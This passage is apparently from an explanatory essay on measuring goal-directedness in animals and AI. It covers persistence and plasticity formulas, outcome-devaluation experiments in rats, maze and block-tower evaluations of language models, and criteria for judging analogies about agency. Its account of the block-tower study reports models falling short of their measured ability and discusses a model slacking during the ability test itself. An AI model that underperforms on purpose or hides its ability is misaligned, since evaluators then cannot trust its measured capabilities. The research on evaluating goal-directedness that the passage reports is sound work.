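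"Arbitrary" also seems too strong in general. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and a frame chosen that way isn't arbitrary. They leave the mathematics of frames to later work, including any rule for translating a verdict from one frame to another. Until such a rule exists, the safest practice is to state the frame along with the score. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly accepts that there are usually many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and works out what each interpretation requires of the system's visible behaviour.

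*The Veto Variable* (2026), which is about how agents respond to human override, replies directly to the worry that attributing a goal is only interpretation. It argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. This accepts most of what the critics say, but it is enough for the paper's argument, which is meant to hold for any goal that meets certain conditions. It therefore doesn't matter much which of those goals an observer attributes. An argument that depends on one particular goal would need more than this reply.

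### Measures without a goal

Two other proposals from 2026 avoid having to choose a goal. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* measures how predictably a system's states and actions are connected with what happens next. One part of the measure is the uncertainty that remains about the result once we know the system's state and action. If pushing a door always opens it, this uncertainty is 0 bits, and if the door opens half the time, it is 1 bit. Another part measures how hard it is to tell the system's own states and actions apart.

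*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a condition that can rule systems out but can't establish that one is an agent. The system must transform the information it receives irreversibly, and the way it does so must be able to adapt over time. A lookup table with fixed entries would presumably fail. So might the perfect mouse, if it has an unchanging reflex that turns it towards the smell of cheese, although MEG gives that mouse the highest possible score.

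Neither proposal can replace a score for how well a goal explains the choices. A robot that opens every door it pushes has the same control over doors whether it is delivering a parcel or wandering. An observer who wants to know where it will go next still has to suggest a destination and check how well that destination predicts the robot's route.

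## Testing animals and language models by changing their circumstances

Moving the lamp showed which mouse followed the smell of cheese and which followed the light. Scientists ran tests like this on real animals long before anyone tried them on AI. A biologist might push an organism off course, and a psychologist might spoil the food a rat is working for. In each case, the experimenter needs to know how a goal-directed system would respond, and what other kinds of system might respond the same way.

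### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of biology often mention two signs of a goal. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and is close to what Flint calls robustness. *Plasticity* is the tendency to reach the same end from different starting points. A torpedo homing in on a ship is persistent if it turns towards a noisy pod of whales but resumes the chase once they have passed, and plastic if it can find the ship from the south as well as from the west.

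Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned both ideas into numbers. Their measure of persistence compares a system's moves with chance:

persistence = (G ÷ N − R) ÷ (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that go towards the goal, and R is the share that would go towards it if the system moved at random. In open space, R is usually a half. If 80 of the delivery robot's 100 moves take it closer to the flats, its persistence is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If walls block many of the moves away from the flats, so that a robot moving at random would get closer 70% of the time, the same record gives a persistence of only (0.8 − 0.7) ÷ 0.3, or about 0.33. The formula has no term for disturbances because a disturbance might have put the robot in any of its positions.

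To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by the line's slope. If a robot always goes straight to the flats, each extra metre of distance adds a metre to its path, so its plasticity is 1. If it wanders, and each extra metre of distance adds four metres to its path, its plasticity is 0.25.

Lee and McShea tried the measures on the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in a straight line and then tumbles into a random new direction. It swims further between tumbles when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. They used recordings of bacteria in a channel with more of the chemical at one end, and noted each bacterium's position every half second. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, so only about 52 of every 100 moves went up the gradient. To measure plasticity,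 they chose a line across the channel as the goal and used only the bacteria that reached it. Each extra unit of starting distance added 1.4 units of path, giving a plasticity of 0.71. A line further up the gradient gave 0.50.

Lee and McShea took the difference between the low persistence and the high plasticity as evidence that these are partly separate abilities. The two can certainly differ, since somebody who edges towards a goal in tiny zigzags has high persistence and low plasticity. But the bacteria are doubtful evidence for this. If a bacterium's moves were all the same length and 52 in 100 went the right way, it would make a net gain of 4 moves in every 100. Its path would be about 25 times its starting distance, and its plasticity would be 0.04. For differences in length alone to raise this to 0.71, the moves up the gradient would have to be more than five times as long as the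 moves down it. A more likely explanation is that bacteria that wandered for a long time didn't reach the line before the recording ended, and so weren't counted. Lee and McShea mention these bacteria but see no reason to think that leaving them out would bias the slope.

Lee and McShea also asked a man to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Over 40 runs, he began to feel the heat about four grid units from the source on average, and his persistence was significantly higher within that range. His persistence was still above zero outside the range, partly because he could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn back from them to explore new ground. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that he was sensing the heat. His plasticity was only 0.18, far below the bacteria's, but Lee and McShea give this difference little weight because the two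 set-ups were so different.

Using these measures means assuming that a system has a goal and that the observer knows where it is, and the measures can't establish either. A marble that rolls slowly through syrup to the bottom of a bowl makes every move in the right direction and takes a direct path, so it scores 1 on both measures, higher than the bacteria and the man. A high score does not require internal search either. A bacterium only has to tumble less often while conditions are improving, and it never compares routes.

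### What would the cat have done?

The measure of plasticity counts only paths that reach the goal, but plenty of goal-directed behaviour fails. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. We think the cat is after a mouse and not a bird, although nothing it actually does settles this.

The natural reply is that if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have caught it, chasing it if necessary. Tugby (2024) argues in *The property of goal-directedness* that definitions based on what something would do in other circumstances have counterexamples. Philosophers had the same problem when they tried to define properties such as fragility by what an object would do if struck.

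Suppose a cat is hunting mice, but its owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat prefers salmon and would forget the mouse, so it is false that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared. We could add the condition that the cat's desires stay the same, but something outside an animal can also interfere. A bird of prey may keep trying to kill but always miss because its prey casts confusing shadows.

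The definition can also credit an animal with too many goals. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go for it, but this doesn't mean it is crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

Saying that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing got in the way doesn't solve the problem, because nobody could list everything that might get in the way. If we instead define an obstacle as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, we are saying only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't, which is just as true of a cushion. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no definition of this kind can work. He thinks the difficulties make it worth considering that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, which explains what the system would do but is distinct from it.

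The argument is strongest against definitions that rest on a single conditional statement. An observer can predict the salmon case correctly by supposing that the cat wants food, likes salmon best and doesn't know that any is coming, so this case doesn't refute Shah's account. The cream case is harder, because the observer has to distinguish what the cat is pursuing now from what it would want if it had the chance. Tugby also describes a looser approach to dispositions, which requires the right result only in a suitable proportion of cases. Tugby calls this one of the more promising proposals, though it has problems too.

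The examples are useful warnings for experimenters, whatever they mean for definitions. An animal with a goal can fail a test because the test took the goal away or because something stopped the animal from pursuing it. An animal can also pass while pursuing something other than the goal being tested.

### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists deliberately do something like what the cat's owner did, in a test called *outcome devaluation*. If an animal stops wanting a result and also stops doing what used to produce it, the behaviour probably depended on wanting the result.

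First, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Next, away from the lever, the experimenter lets it eat pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride. The injection makes the rat ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. A second group of rats gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so illness alone can't explain any difference between the groups.

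The experimenters withhold pellets in the final stage because otherwise the rat could learn directly that pressing now brings something nasty, and even a rat that pressed without thinking about food would slow down. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are horrible. Adams and Dickinson published the first such experiment in 1981, and the rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

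In a classic experiment published the following year, Adams varied the amount of training. One group of rats made 100 presses that were rewarded with food, and another made 500. After the food was no longer attractive, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than rats that still liked the food, while those with 500 pressed just as much.

Psychologists call the first group's pressing a goal-directed action and the second group's a *habit*, which the situation triggers without any thought of the food. This use of "goal-directed" is narrower than Shah's because it requires the animal to represent the result. Before the food went bad, an observer who assumed that both groups wanted food would have predicted both groups' behaviour equally well.

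Passing this test doesn't require internal search. Suppose a rat stores how reliably the lever brings food, say 0.8, and how much it likes the food, say 10. It presses with a strength of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If illness changes the 10 to −5, the strength becomes −4 and the rat stops. A rat with a habit stores only the final 8, which stays the same when the food loses its appeal. The first rat passes the test by multiplying two stored values, without generating a list of options and choosing among them.

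In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a desire for the result and a belief that the action will bring it about. Devaluation tests the desire. To test the belief, an experimenter can change what the action does, for example by letting the animal reach food only by backing away from it. An animal that keeps approaching, and so drives the food away, does not seem to be acting on a correct belief about how to get it, even if it would stop approaching food that had made it ill.

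### Other reasons for pressing, or for stopping

A rat may press a lever less for reasons that have little to do with a plan to get food. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to do two things in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a drink. After one session with sugar water as the reward, eight rats immediately received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had been injected immediately did less of the second action but just as much of the first.

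This is odd if the rats were working towards sugar and no longer wanted it, because then neither action was worth taking. Balleine and colleagues think that the action nearest the reward depends partly on a *Pavlovian* process, in which things the animal associates with food make it more or less eager, whatever it believes about the effects of its actions. In a second experiment, some of the rats tasted the sugar again after being ill, and these rats did less of the first action too. Apparently they had to discover that they now disliked sugar before this could affect the first action, much as a noughts-and-crosses champion has to hear that the rules have changed before playing differently.

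A rat that keeps pressing the lever after the treatment is not necessarily acting out of habit, because the treatment may have failed to put it off the food. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats that kept pressing also visited the food tray less often than rats that still liked the food. This is good evidence that they no longer liked the food but pressed anyway.

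Another method is to let an animal eat its fill before the test, but then it may press less because it is full or sleepy. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse therefore took the test twice, once after 45 minutes with the flavour it had been earning and once after 45 minutes with a different flavour. Mice with little training pressed less after the flavour they had worked for than after the other one. They had eaten similar amounts both times, so fullness can't explain the difference.

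*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that spoiling the food made no difference to rats' pressing after two or eight training sessions, reduced it after 16, and again made no difference after 31. Repetition alone does not easily explain this pattern, because rats with only two sessions had hardly had time to form a habit through long practice.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) gives further evidence that the amount of practice doesn't by itself determine whether a habit forms. When a lever works throughout a long session, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to make a habit. But when the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, rats still pressed less for spoiled food after about 1,054 rewarded presses, apparently because they could earn food during only half the tones. When Bouton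 and his collaborators let them earn food during every tone, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once it can count on the reward.

Dickinson had proposed a different explanation, that a habit forms when an animal no longer notices that pressing more brings more food. The tone experiments don't fit this explanation well, because the rats pressed and got food while the tone was on, but rarely pressed and got little food while it was off. But Dickinson and Bouton agree that the same movement can be a goal-directed action or a habit. Bouton also reports that habits can be reversed, for instance by an unexpected reward or a move to a different cage. A devaluation test therefore shows what was controlling an animal's behaviour at the time of the test, which may later change.

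### Could the model have done better?

An experimenter can't make a language model ill, but can tell it what to aim for and then change how much work this takes. If the model does badly, it may lack the ability, like the beginner at chess, or not be using it, like the bored expert. Tom Everitt and colleagues applied the formula for distinguishing these cases in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on the parts of a task.

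In one task, the model has to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and stack them into the tallest possible tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model acts by typing commands to measure or stack them. Each measurement has a typical error of about 10% of the block's height, but the model can take as many as it likes. Suppose two blocks are 9 and 8.5 centimetres tall. A model that measures each of them once will rank them in the wrong order about one time in three. If it measures each 16 times and takes the averages, it will rank them wrongly about one time in twenty.

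In a separate test, Everitt and colleagues gave the model one block and asked for the block's height. They recorded the errors in its answers, then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it measures as tallest. If the model builds shorter towers than the simulated builder, it is not using its full ability to measure.

With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make a tower of 17.5 centimetres. Suppose a model's towers average 16.8 centimetres, and the simulation based on the model's measuring errors reaches 17.4. The model's score is (16.8 − 15) ÷ (17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

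In the first of three other tasks, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. The third was the same except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

The eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were tested in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced them all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell short, especially when they had to measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it did not take any.

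The score measured more than skill. The GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a tower to order when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower. Everitt and colleagues checked separately whether the models did worse on larger tasks because those tasks involved more text, and found that this did not fully explain the drop. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In a further test of persistence, the tower fell down during building and the model could rebuild it or give up. The results mostly matched the other scores, except for the Gemini models.

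Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its ability.

The method can overestimate how goal-directed a model is if the model also slacks off during the test of its abilities. If the model whose towers average 16.8 centimetres had measured the single block just as carelessly, the simulated builder would also have reached only 16.8 centimetres, and the model would have scored a perfect 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. Their results support this for measuring, but it may not hold for every model and task.

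A low score also has more than one explanation. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops after one measurement may be pursuing those aims effectively, just as a person who rushes a dull job may be eager to get home. The score measures only how well the model pursues the goal in its instructions, so it can't show that the model lacks goals of its own.

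A system could get a high score without searching internally. A short script that measures every block 20 times and stacks the two with the highest averages would do very well on the first task. Dividing the blocks into equal towers comes closer to requiring search. Five blocks can form two towers in 15 ways, and a model could compare them all. But it could also follow a rule of thumb, such as always adding the tallest remaining block to the shorter tower. This often works, but with blocks of 9, 9, 6, 6 and 6 centimetres it produces towers of 21 and 15, when two towers of 18 are possible. To get evidence of search, a tester could choose blocks on which the simple rules fail. Even then, the model might search in the reasoning it writes out before answering, not inside the network.

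### Rotated mazes and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* varies a model's surroundings and also examines its internals. Raghu Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, a text map of a square grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from completely open to mazes with only one route between any two points.

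On open grids, all of the model's moves were on a shortest path, but in the mazes only about 67% were. A model doesn't need to search on an open grid because it can just step toward the goal, but that rule leads into dead ends in a maze. The fall in accuracy might mean that the model relies partly on this rule, or that it searches but makes more mistakes when the routes are complicated.

Next, Arghal and colleagues rotated each grid by 90 degrees, reflected it, or swapped the start and the goal, among other changes. A model that was pursuing the goal should do equally well, since the shortest path stays the same length, whereas one that had learned to favour certain directions or layouts might do worse. The researchers found no significant difference in any of their measures. This counts against a simple bias such as "usually go right", but a fixed rule like "step towards the goal" would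 also pass the test.

They then added a key, which opened a door on the way to the goal in some grids and was useless in others because there was no door. They also made grids with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one route.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equal routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
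| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model could evidently pursue an intermediate goal when it needed to. But it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. In those grids, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, though about 97% of its moves were optimal. Some wrong moves would lead towards the key by chance, so the 75% needs the correction that Lee and McShea apply to persistence. If half of random mistakes would lead towards the key, the model's persistence towards it is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. If 70% would, it is only about 0.17. The two-route grids give clearer evidence, because a model that wasn't pursuing the key would not be expected to favour the key's side.

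Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions didn't always override this association. The model may have a weak goal of collecting keys, or the letter that stands for a key may just trigger movement towards it, as a lever triggers pressing in a rat with a habit. A version of devaluation could help to distinguish these explanations. If the experimenters told the model that touching the key would end the run in failure, a model that valued keys for the progress they bring should avoid it. A model that still moved towards the key would look more like the rat that keeps pressing for food it dislikes.

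### Reading the model's map

A model that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing a goal with an inaccurate map. To find out what map GPT-OSS-20B was using, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small separate programs that predict something from a network's internal activity.

The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly from the activity just before the model began to reason, and up to 76% on some grids. Its map of the walls was imprecise. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, within two squares on average even on the largest grids, but often missed the exact square. A simpler probe, which could use only weighted sums of the activity, identified about 39% of the squares. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover, but another probe predicted the model's next move more accurately, getting it right 66% of the time compared with 42% before.

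Before the model reasoned, this second probe also predicted the next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing each move at random. This is some evidence of a plan, but random guessing is easy to beat because a path across a grid often continues in a straight line.

Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's mistakes would have been correct moves on the map they had recovered. On average, about 58% of them were. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the agreement must be luck. When the goal lies diagonally across open squares, two of the four possible moves are correct, so many wrong moves will count as correct even on a badly mistaken map. Overall, the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did, at about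 87% against 82%. The recovered map did better only when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal.

The largest uncertainty is whether the model uses the information that the probes found, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing one layer at a time, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's choice of moves. The choice changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the text described the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing that much activity is close to giving the model a different grid or a different answer. It would be better evidence that the model steers by an internal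 map if moving only the goal on that map made the model head for the new square.

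## Judging whether an analogy shows anything about agency

When we compare a language model that heads for a useless key to a rat that presses a lever out of habit, we are using an analogy. The rat is the *source*, the familiar case we reason from, and the model is the *target*, the case we want to understand. Thermostats, bottle caps and lookup tables often serve as sources in arguments about AI. How much we can learn from them depends on what the example is used for and whether the similarity is relevant to the conclusion.

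### Four uses for an example

One *counterexample* is enough to refute a general claim. Filan's bottle cap refutes the claim that anything which makes a result far more likely is optimising for it, and it doesn't need to resemble an AI to do so. An example can similarly prove that something exists. *analogy bank for ai safety* suggests mentioning cigarettes to a techno-optimist who won't grant that a technology might do more harm than good. The example should settle that general point, but AI could still be a different sort of technology.

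A *paradigm case* is a clear member of a category that helps people recognise others. The same post suggests using gain-of-function research to explain "dual-use" technology, which can serve both good and harmful ends. In this research, scientists give viruses and other organisms new abilities. A person planning a journey is a paradigm case of goal-directedness. But we can't tell from a paradigm case alone how far something can differ from it and still belong to the category.

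The two cases in a *matched pair* differ in only one feature, so that feature is responsible for any difference in outcome. The minimax program and the lookup table are close to a matched pair, as long as both receive any new rules.

A *graded series* changes a case a little at a time. Dennett's series of improvements to the thermostat makes it plausible that having beliefs and desires is a matter of degree. But one can build a series between almost any two things, so a series proves little unless each step adds more of the feature in question. Dennett's steps add senses, knowledge of geography and a choice of fuels, and we can't tell from the series which of these matters most.

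An example may work well as a counterexample but badly as an analogy. Suppose someone says that a neural network can't be an optimiser because it is "just a complicated bottle cap". The bottle cap was a good counterexample, but the speaker is now using it as an analogy, and has to show that the network resembles it in a way that bears on whether the network is an optimiser.

### How far to trust intuitions

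All four uses rely on our judgement of particular cases. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that intuitions are to philosophy what experimental data are to science, so a definition should mostly agree with them in simple and obvious cases. Shimi, Campolo and Collman took up this idea in their literature review and added that a definition may contradict an intuition only if it is solidly grounded in most of the other basic intuitions.

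If intuitions about agency are data, some are stronger evidence than others. Hardly anybody thinks a bottle cap is trying to keep the water in, so if a definition implies this, that is strong evidence against it. People disagree about whether trees are agents, so classifying them either way counts little against a definition. Intuitions can also all be wrong in the same way, like measurements from one faulty instrument.

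Users of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, made an error of this kind. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was surprised that very short conversations with it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to see a mind behind such a program is now called the *ELIZA effect*.

People don't always attribute minds to machines, though. When Marchesi and colleagues studied how people explain a humanoid robot's actions, participants slightly favoured the design stance, which explains actions by how the robot works, but in some situations they appealed to mental states. The three reviewers thought that the ELIZA effect might be weaker when people judge a machine's actions than when they interact with it. This may be right, but the two cases also differ because ELIZA produced only words and the robot had a body. A better test would let half the participants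 talk to a program and give the other half transcripts of the same conversations.

Until somebody does this, we should trust our intuitions less when a system talks to us. Our feeling that a chatbot wants something is weaker evidence than our feeling that a bottle cap wants nothing.

### Relevantly similar to a planner

Daniel Kokotajlo asked why the reviewers had left out what he considered the obvious definition of goal-directedness. Its paradigm case is a system that explicitly represents a possible future, considers a range of plans, judges how well each would bring that future about, and follows one. Anything else counts as goal-directed if it is "relevantly similar" to this system.

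Shimi thought Kokotajlo's definition was the intentional stance again, with a perfectly rational system as the paradigm. Kokotajlo agreed that the two are close. But his definition leaves open which kind of similarity is relevant, while under the intentional stance all that matters is whether we can predict a thing well by treating it as a planner, not how it works inside.

We have to decide which similarities to a planner are relevant, because everything resembles a planner in some respect. A parcel takes the same route through a park as the robot carrying it, but that doesn't make the parcel goal-directed. Kokotajlo saw it as an advantage that the word "relevantly" makes us ask why we want to know whether something is goal-directed.

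A similarity between a planner and another system is relevant when it helps to explain, in the planner's case, the thing we want to know about the other system. Whether a similarity is relevant therefore depends on our purpose. Suppose a delivery robot finds its way by rules of thumb and has no stored destination, but still gets round every obstacle we put in front of it. The robot is relevantly similar to a planner if we want to know where the parcel will end up, but not if we want to redirect the robot to the hospital by changing one entry in its memory, because there is no such entry. Two people who both accept the definition may still disagree about the robot until they say what they want to predict.

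### What an argument by analogy needs

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem of relevance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), someone arguing by analogy starts with known similarities between a source and a target, then infers that the target plausibly has a further feature of the source, or something like it. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

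We can't measure the strength of an argument from analogy by counting similarities. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. For example, if one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same goes for congruent line segments. But although swans of the same colour often gather in groups, we shouldn't conclude that congruent line segments do too.

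Mary Hesse (1966) proposed writing the two cases in parallel columns. Similarities then run across the page, and the connections within each case run down it. She set three conditions:

- The two cases must share some observable properties.
- In the source, there must be a causal connection between the shared properties and the further feature, and no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could exist in the target.
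- The target must not be known to lack any property or causal relation that is essential to the source.

Physicists once used the flow of fluids as a model for the flow of heat. On Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

Her conditions are too strict. Analogies in mathematics don't involve observable properties or causes. Benjamin Franklin had no causal explanation when he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and its crooked path. He suggested that lightning might also be attracted to pointed metal, and proposed an experiment to find out. The encyclopedia's entry adds that an analogy's purpose determines which differences are essential.

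In *Analogy*, Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A thermostat can therefore be analogous to a device that controls the water level in a tank, although water and warmth are not much alike. On Gentner's earlier account, a feature is more likely to carry over from one thing to the other when it belongs to a connected system of relations than when it stands alone.

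A closer match in structure can still support a worse inference. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But freezing temperatures make life less likely, so the analogy should give us more hope of life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

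Paul Bartha instead starts with the source, where he requires a clear link between the known similarities and the further feature. He also requires some reason to think the same link could hold in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his approach with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so perhaps of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume.

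To check this, we need to know why squares do best. If the perimeter is 12, neighbouring sides add up to 6, and the area is 5 × 1 = 5, 4 × 2 = 8 or, for the square, 3 × 3 = 9. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Now take a box with a surface area of 24. Its faces come in three matching pairs, so the areas of three different faces add up to 12. Multiplying those three areas gives the square of the volume, because each edge appears twice:

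(length × width) × (width × height) × (height × length) = volume²

The fact about products also holds for three numbers, so the volume is greatest when each face has an area of 4. The product of the areas is then 64 and the volume is 8, so the box is a cube with sides of 2. Checking the connection turned this analogy into a proof, which we usually can't do with analogies about agency.

John Norton doubts that any general rule justifies analogies. He thinks each one depends on particular facts. Galileo, for example, could infer mountains on the moon from points of light beyond the edge of the sunlit area because light and shadow behave there as they do on Earth. The encyclopedia objects that we often don't know the relevant facts, and then Norton's theory gives us no way to evaluate the analogy. A short list of criteria is still useful if we don't treat it as a formula.

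### Six criteria

The following list combines these theories with the debate about agency.

1. The analogy specifies which feature carries over. The standard form of the argument already requires this. Ngo's rocket analogy meets it, because it specifies a difference that disappears only in a case that can't arise.
2. That feature bears on the conclusion. This comes from Hesse's causal condition and Bartha's looser requirement of a clear connection.
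3. A contrast case isolates the feature. Neither Hesse nor Bartha asks for one. The criterion is a synthesis, based on the matched pairs in the agency debate and on ordinary experimental practice.
4. The analogy predicts the result of a new change. Shah asks this of a goal, and extending it to analogies is also a synthesis.
5. The analogy doesn't borrow the goal of a designer or of evolution. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's norms to be its own, and Filan distinguished the bottle cap from its designer. Turning these points into a test for analogies is again a synthesis.
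6. Known differences don't undo the analogy. This comes from Hesse's third condition and from Bartha's requirement that the same connection could hold in the target.

The fifth criterion concerns who does the adapting rather than who sets the task, since every machine gets its task from somebody. For the noughts-and-crosses table, the maker does the adapting.

### A footballer and a robot

The physicist Max Tegmark calls behaviour goal-oriented when it is easier to explain by its effects than by its cause. His example is a footballer who scores the winning goal. The ball's flight is easiest to explain by the kick and Newton's laws, but the player's behaviour is easiest to explain by her wanting her team to score.

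Suppose engineers build a robot that takes penalties, and someone says it is trying to score, just as a human player is. For the analogy to hold, the robot should choose a kick by where it will send the ball, as the player does. This matters to whether it is trying to score, because a player who chooses this way will choose a different kick if something changes where a kick would send the ball.

The player can compensate for the wind, but the ball can't. Suppose she wants to hit a spot three metres to the right of the centre of the goal, and a crosswind will carry the ball one metre to the right. If she can feel the wind before she kicks, she aims two metres to the right of the centre. If the wind starts just after she has kicked towards the three-metre spot, the ball arrives four metres from the centre and misses, because the post is only 3.66 metres from the centre.

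Now we turn on a large fan and let the robot take a practice kick. If it then aims two metres to the right, it has responded as the player would. Its makers may have stored a correction for every wind, so we should also try something they didn't plan for, such as a heavier ball or a goal in a different place. If it adjusts each time after one practice kick, the robot is doing the adapting itself, because its makers gave it the task of scoring but aren't there to work out the new kicks.

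The robot has no muscles and presumably feels no excitement, but these differences don't affect where it aims. The analogy therefore succeeds, and it also lets us predict, for example, that the robot will aim for the other side if the goalkeeper moves. But it gives us no reason to expect the robot to mind being substituted. A footballer may mind because she enjoys playing or wants to impress the manager, and the test revealed no counterpart to either in the robot.

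### Bubbles and bacteria

The commenter who compared bubbles in boiling water with bacteria concluded that things are optimisers only in the minds of people who see them that way. On this view, a bacterium seems like an agent only because we understand it less well than we understand a bubble.

Of the similarities the commenter listed, moving along a gradient seems to bear most on agency, but it has a different cause in each case. The water pressure is higher below a bubble than above it, so the water pushes the bubble up. The bacterium moves towards sugar by swimming with its own energy and tumbling less often while the sugar concentration is rising, not because the sugar pushes it.

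A bacterium that couldn't detect sugar would swim aimlessly in the same water, so a normal bacterium's movement toward sugar depends on detecting it. A bubble has no comparable ability that could be removed.

We can also test the analogy by adding an obstacle. Suppose we stretch a very fine mesh across the water, leaving a gap at one side. A bubble that rises under the mesh will stay there unless a current moves it. A bacterium under a similar mesh, with sugar on the other side, will keep tumbling and setting off in new directions, so it may find the gap. We would therefore be wrong to predict the bacterium's behaviour from the bubble's.

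The reader who wanted an optimiser to have at least two ways of acting would count a bubble as one only if we said it had the "option" of moving some other way. That reader was content to leave the matter fuzzy, but describing a bubble as having options doesn't improve any prediction about it.

The analogy therefore doesn't show that a bacterium's agency depends on our ignorance. Bubbles are still a good counterexample to the idea that anything that grows, splits and moves in a lifelike way must be an agent. The commenter also thought that if we fully understood worms, we might see their squirming as we see a bubble's wobbling. That could be true, but we would have to study worms to find out.

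The table applies the criteria to these cases and some earlier ones.

| Comparison | Feature that should carry over | Contrast case | Result of a new change | Whose goal? | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table and a player who wants to win | Choosing winning moves | Minimax program | Reversed rules: it plays the old moves | Its maker's | No |
| Thermostat and a person who wants warmth | Correcting the temperature | Boiler running at a constant level | Open window: it responds. Wrong wiring: it keeps cooling a cold room | The householder's, but it makes the corrections itself | Partly |
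| Bottle cap and a guard | Keeping water in | Special cap that lets water in but not out | Spilt water: it stays outside | The designer's | No |
| Ball in a valley and a walker going down | Reaching the bottom from many places | Ball with a robot | Wall: the ball stops | Nobody's | Only on a clear slope |
| Ball with a robot and the same walker | Getting past obstacles | Ball alone | Wall: the robot lifts the ball over | The makers', but the robot does the adapting | Yes, for obstacles it can handle |
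| Footballer and a planner | Choosing a kick by its effect | Ball in flight | Wind: she changes her aim | Her own | Yes |
| Ball in flight and a planner | Ending up in the goal | Footballer | Wind: it drifts wide | The footballer's | No |
| Bubbles and bacteria | Moving along a gradient | Bacterium that can't detect sugar | Mesh: the bubble stays put | Nobody's, for the bubble | No |

### Evolution and the training of AI

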